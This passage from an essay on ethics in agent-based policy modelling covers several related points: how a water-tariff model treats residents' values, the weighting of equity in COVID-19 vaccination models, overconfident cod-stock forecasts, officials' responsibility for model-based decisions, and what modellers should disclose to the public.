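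Differences in behaviour may also have nothing to do with values. Zachreson, Miller and Savulescu (2025), in *Integrating ethics into infectious disease modelling*, describe a large agent-based study by Harris and colleagues that accounts for how jobs, household size and class size are related. This lets researchers test what causes the differences in infection between ethnic groups. A modeller who ignored these relationships might attribute a group's higher infection rate to disregard for rules, when the actual cause is that its members live in larger households and can't work from home. Before giving a group different values, a modeller should check how much of its behaviour such circumstances explain.

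Modellers group households into types because they lack data on individuals. This does no harm if they only want to know how much water the town will use. To answer any question about particular households, they should vary the responses within each type and check that variation against meter readings.

### When the policy changes the values

The example keeps the share of universalists fixed while the policy runs, which makes a policy that strengthens the value look less effective than it is. If 38% of households are universalist, the tariff saves 9.34% and the campaign 8.84%. But the campaign is meant to make people care about the river. If it raises the share from 38% to 41%, it saves 9.38%, more than the tariff.

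The tariff might have the opposite effect if people who pay more for water start to feel entitled to use it. In the model, the tariff works best on people who aren't universalists, so if the share of universalists fell from 38% to 30%, the tariff's savings would rise from 9.34% to 9.9%. The loss would appear only if the council later tried a campaign, which would then save 7.4% instead of 8.84%. A modeller can catch this by simulating policies one after another as well as separately.

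There is still a good case for keeping values fixed, since a water tariff disrupts people's lives far less than moving abroad does. But the tariff could change what people think a value requires without changing the value itself. A resident who cares about nature might feel that she has done her share by paying the peak price, and so take longer showers even though her survey score stays the same.

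A modeller cannot use a survey to predict how far a new policy will change people, but can calculate how large a change would reverse the advice and judge whether a change of that size is plausible. Here, a change of only three percentage points would be enough. Repeating the survey after the policy starts would show whether it has happened.

### A good total and the people who lose

Suppose the tariff raises the price of every cubic metre by 10%. Universalist households, which had already saved water, cut their use by 5%, so their bills rise by 4.5%. The others cut theirs by 12%, so their bills fall by 3.2%. The town's total saving doesn't show this difference.

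Pandemic modellers have faced the same problem with higher stakes. Zarebski, Tellioglu and colleagues (2025), in *Including frameworks of public health ethics in computational modelling of infectious disease*, built a model that chooses how many people to vaccinate against COVID-19 in a population like Melbourne's, with 4.4 million people under 70 and 605,000 aged 70 or over. They score each choice on three measures:

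- the total number of days that people spend in hospital;
- how unequally the two age groups share the hospital days caused by infection, per head;
- how unequally they share those caused by side effects of the vaccine, per head.

The researchers put each measure on a scale from 0 to 1 and combine them with weights that add up to 1:

loss = (1 − *a* − *b*) × total burden + *a* × inequality of infection burden + *b* × inequality of side effects

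For every pair of weights, the program tries vaccination rates in steps of 2% for both groups and picks the combination with the lowest loss. An official can then see which priorities lead to which policy.

The exercise also shows that expressing a value as a formula can give it strange implications. In this model, a vaccinated person under 70 has three times the expected burden of side effects of a vaccinated older person. Perfect equality therefore means vaccinating younger people at a third of the older group's rate, so at most one in three of them, but it can also be achieved by vaccinating nobody. The researchers found no single best policy for someone who cares only about this kind of equality, so even their most extreme version gives the total burden a weight of 1%.

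How much the weights matter depends on the values involved. Zachreson and colleagues report that, in Zarebski's team's study of COVID-19 vaccination, the goals of minimizing the total burden and sharing it equally conflicted only under extreme priorities, but the conflicts over side effects persisted across a range of scenarios. Young and colleagues studied school closures in Hong Kong and found that the best policy depended on the weights given to missed school days and the cost of screening.

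Modellers can fairly say that a council has to pick one policy, and that published weights are better than hidden ones. The council should still see the results for each group next to the score, and know the range of weights over which the advice stays the same.

### Leaving values out

A modeller who leaves values out to avoid these risks still makes a judgement about values. In the tariff example, deleting the rule for universalists makes the tariff win by 10 points, which is right only if nobody responds more to the river than to the price. Giving everyone the average response hides whose bills will rise.

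*Ethical frameworks should be applied to computational modelling of infectious disease interventions* argues that the thousands of pandemic models imply priorities for public health, whether or not their builders state them. Zarebski and colleagues give the example of models that compare policies by total hospital admissions or lives saved, regardless of who benefits. Many models do this, and the approach resembles utilitarian ethics. A team may have chosen the measure simply because hospitals report it, but the measure still ranks an equal and an unequal outcome the same if their totals match.

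According to Zachreson and colleagues, a review by Rumpler and Lipsitch found that almost all studies of the best way to distribute COVID-19 vaccines left out differences between groups. Zachreson and colleagues also ask how a model could measure the freedom people lose under a lockdown if its agents can't make choices.

This argument is stronger for the values that judge a policy than for the values inside the agents. Somebody has to decide what counts as a good outcome, so leaving that out only hides the decision. But if there is no evidence on how universalist agents respond to a tariff, an invented rule may mislead a council more than a plain average would, because the rule looks like knowledge. Edmonds and ní Aodha note that no general theory says which mechanisms a social model needs, and that leaving out an important one can completely change its results. The sensible course is to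 run the model with and without the agents' values and report any difference in the advice.

### Precise figures from weak data

The worst case that Edmonds and ní Aodha discuss involved mathematical models of a fish stock, not simulated people. Through the 1980s, Canadian officials received model estimates that the cod stock off Newfoundland was growing. Inshore fishermen repeatedly said otherwise, but the industry went on investing. In 1989 the fisheries department revised its models and found that it had overestimated the stock by as much as a factor of two. On 2 July 1992 the government banned cod fishing there, and 30,000 people lost their jobs that day. An official review concluded that scientists had been overconfident in predictions that rested on short and unreliable data series.

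Agent-based models have more assumptions than those fishery models did, so such an error can go unnoticed in more places. The tariff's 9.55% has two decimals because the modeller multiplied invented figures exactly. More runs would not improve the data behind that figure, just as more agents would not improve the data behind the Barcelona population. The remedy is to vary the inputs across their plausible ranges, as with the response figures above, and to round the results accordingly.

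Edmonds and ní Aodha go further and recommend using these models to find out what could go wrong, rather than to predict what will happen. They knew of no case in which an agent-based model had predicted reliably. To illustrate this use, they simulated a sea with many interacting species and ran it 20 times at each level of fishing. The average catch was highest at 50 fish per time step, but at every level above 30, all the fish died out in at least one run. An official who saw only the averages would have chosen a level that risked killing all the fish.

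The fish in this model are invented too, and the researchers do not know whether real ecologies behave the same way. They argue that because nobody can rule it out, a fishery should watch for early signs of collapse. For the water tariff, a modeller could look for runs where poor households cut their water use to unhealthy levels, and the council could monitor the meters for that pattern.

Some modellers aim for something between a precise forecast and a list of possible disasters, which doesn't tell a council what to do. *Justified Stories with Agent-Based Modelling for Local COVID-19 Planning* (Badham, Barbrook-Johnson and colleagues, 2021) presents JuSt-Social, a pandemic model for local planners named after the "justified stories" in the title. A story about how a policy might unfold can help people plan, and it is harder to mistake for a measurement than a percentage given to two decimal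 places.

### Who is responsible for the result

Officials may be glad to let a model make decisions, especially unpopular ones. Perello-Moragues and colleagues warn that in the worst case these tools lead decision-makers to abdicate their responsibility. This usually shows in the council's minutes. If the reason recorded for a water tariff is "the model recommended it", with no explanation of why saving water justified higher bills for some households, nobody has taken responsibility for that trade-off.

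Edmonds and ní Aodha see a wider tendency to turn disputes about values into technical questions. A model can be used to estimate how much each side would gain or lose, but not to determine which side should prevail. *Epistemic responsibility in the face of a pandemic* makes a similar argument about COVID-19. Epidemiologists are not experts in economics, mental health or social policy, so they shouldn't decide alone how to respond to a pandemic.

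Perello-Moragues and colleagues divide the responsibility into three levels. The right-hand column applies their scheme to the invented town.

| Level | What people at this level have to get right | Question about the tariff and the campaign |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The model | Which values matter, which observable facts stand for them, and how agents combine them | Why universalism, and what evidence links it to water use? |
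| The support system built around the model | Whether it is reliable, represents everyone affected, states its assumptions and allows an audit | Can a resident move the cut-off and watch the advice change? |
| The use of the model in policy | Whether officials understand its limits, its impact and the purpose they are using it for | Is the council exploring, forecasting or trying to persuade? |

For the support system, they ask whether the model is robust enough for its results to be defended in a public hearing. This is a demanding test, and the tariff model would fail it if someone asked about the cut-off.

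A model's purpose matters because each use calls for a different quality. A model used to understand a problem needs to represent the situation faithfully, and one used to forecast needs to be accurate. Perello-Moragues and colleagues also count "rhetorical appeal" among the relevant qualities when officials negotiate or enact a policy. This fits badly with their warning about abdication, since people tend to stop questioning a persuasive model. They expect an explicit list of values to make models less of a black box. It probably will for those who read the list, but a label such as "fairness: 0.8" can also give a doubtful number more authority.

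Professional rules offer limited help so far. Boden and McKendrick (2017), in *Model-Based Policymaking*, found no formal agreement on the duties of people who build mathematical models for public health. They proposed standards derived from medical ethics: independence, transparency, doing good and avoiding harm, and justice. Shults, Wildman and Dignum (2018), in *The Ethics of Computer Modeling and Simulation*, offered a framework for analysing the ethics of simulation in general. A discussion of ethical principles for agent-based social simulation began in the field's main journal in 2022. Polhill, Borit and colleagues (2025), in *Ethical Dimensions to Empirical Applications of Agent-Based Social Simulation*, extend it to models that use real data.

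Some of this work might also need approval from an ethics committee. Committees mainly protect study participants, and a simulated town has none. *Should infectious disease modelling research be subject to ethics review?* points out that standards of research integrity also include care towards the people whom research is meant to benefit. By that standard, residents whose bills depend on a model deserve consideration even if no researcher ever speaks to them. A committee can't check the arithmetic for them, but it could refuse to approve a project that has no plan for telling them how the model represents them.

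### What a report should disclose

Melnyk and colleagues end their survey by urging modellers to be explicit about their assumptions. Modellers advising a council also have to explain how each assumption affects the advice. The following entries for the invented town would fit on one page.

| What to disclose | Entry for the tariff and the campaign |
| --- | --- |
| Purpose | To compare two policies, not to forecast the town's water use |
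| Values of the agents | Universalism only, from a regional survey |
| Values used to judge the policies | Water saved, chosen by the council; bills and very low water use reported separately |
| Link from values to actions | Four response figures, all assumed |
| Cut-offs tried | +0.59 to +0.75, giving 45% to 35% universalists |
| Result with values removed | Tariff wins by 10 points if everyone responds like the other households |
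| Result with another theory | Tariff wins with post-materialism, but with borrowed response figures |
| Range in which the ranking holds | Tariff below 23% universalists, campaign above 61%, undecided in between |
| Who loses | Under the tariff, universalist households pay 4.5% more |
| Values over time | Held fixed; a rise of 3 points during the campaign could reverse the advice |
| Interests | Who paid for the model, and whether they gain from either policy |

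Edmonds and ní Aodha advise modellers to present the caveats with the model and its conclusions. In practice, modellers should state the range in which the ranking holds in the same sentence as the recommendation, because a councillor may read nothing else. They should also publish the code and survey settings, so that a critic can try a cut-off the modellers didn't think of.

The residents represented in the model should see this page before the council votes. *Value judgments in a COVID-19 vaccination model* (Harvard, Winsberg and colleagues, 2021) argues that scientific criteria alone can seldom settle the decisions in a model, and that the public should be involved in health modelling. Residents can also correct mistakes of fact. Newfoundland's inshore fishermen were right about the cod, but they had no place in the stock models. Here, a universalist household might explain that it cut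 its water use years ago and has nothing left to save, in which case the campaign's 20% is far too high. A poor household might say that it would stop watering its vegetables before shortening its showers. The modeller should print such objections next to the results, along with any changes made in response.
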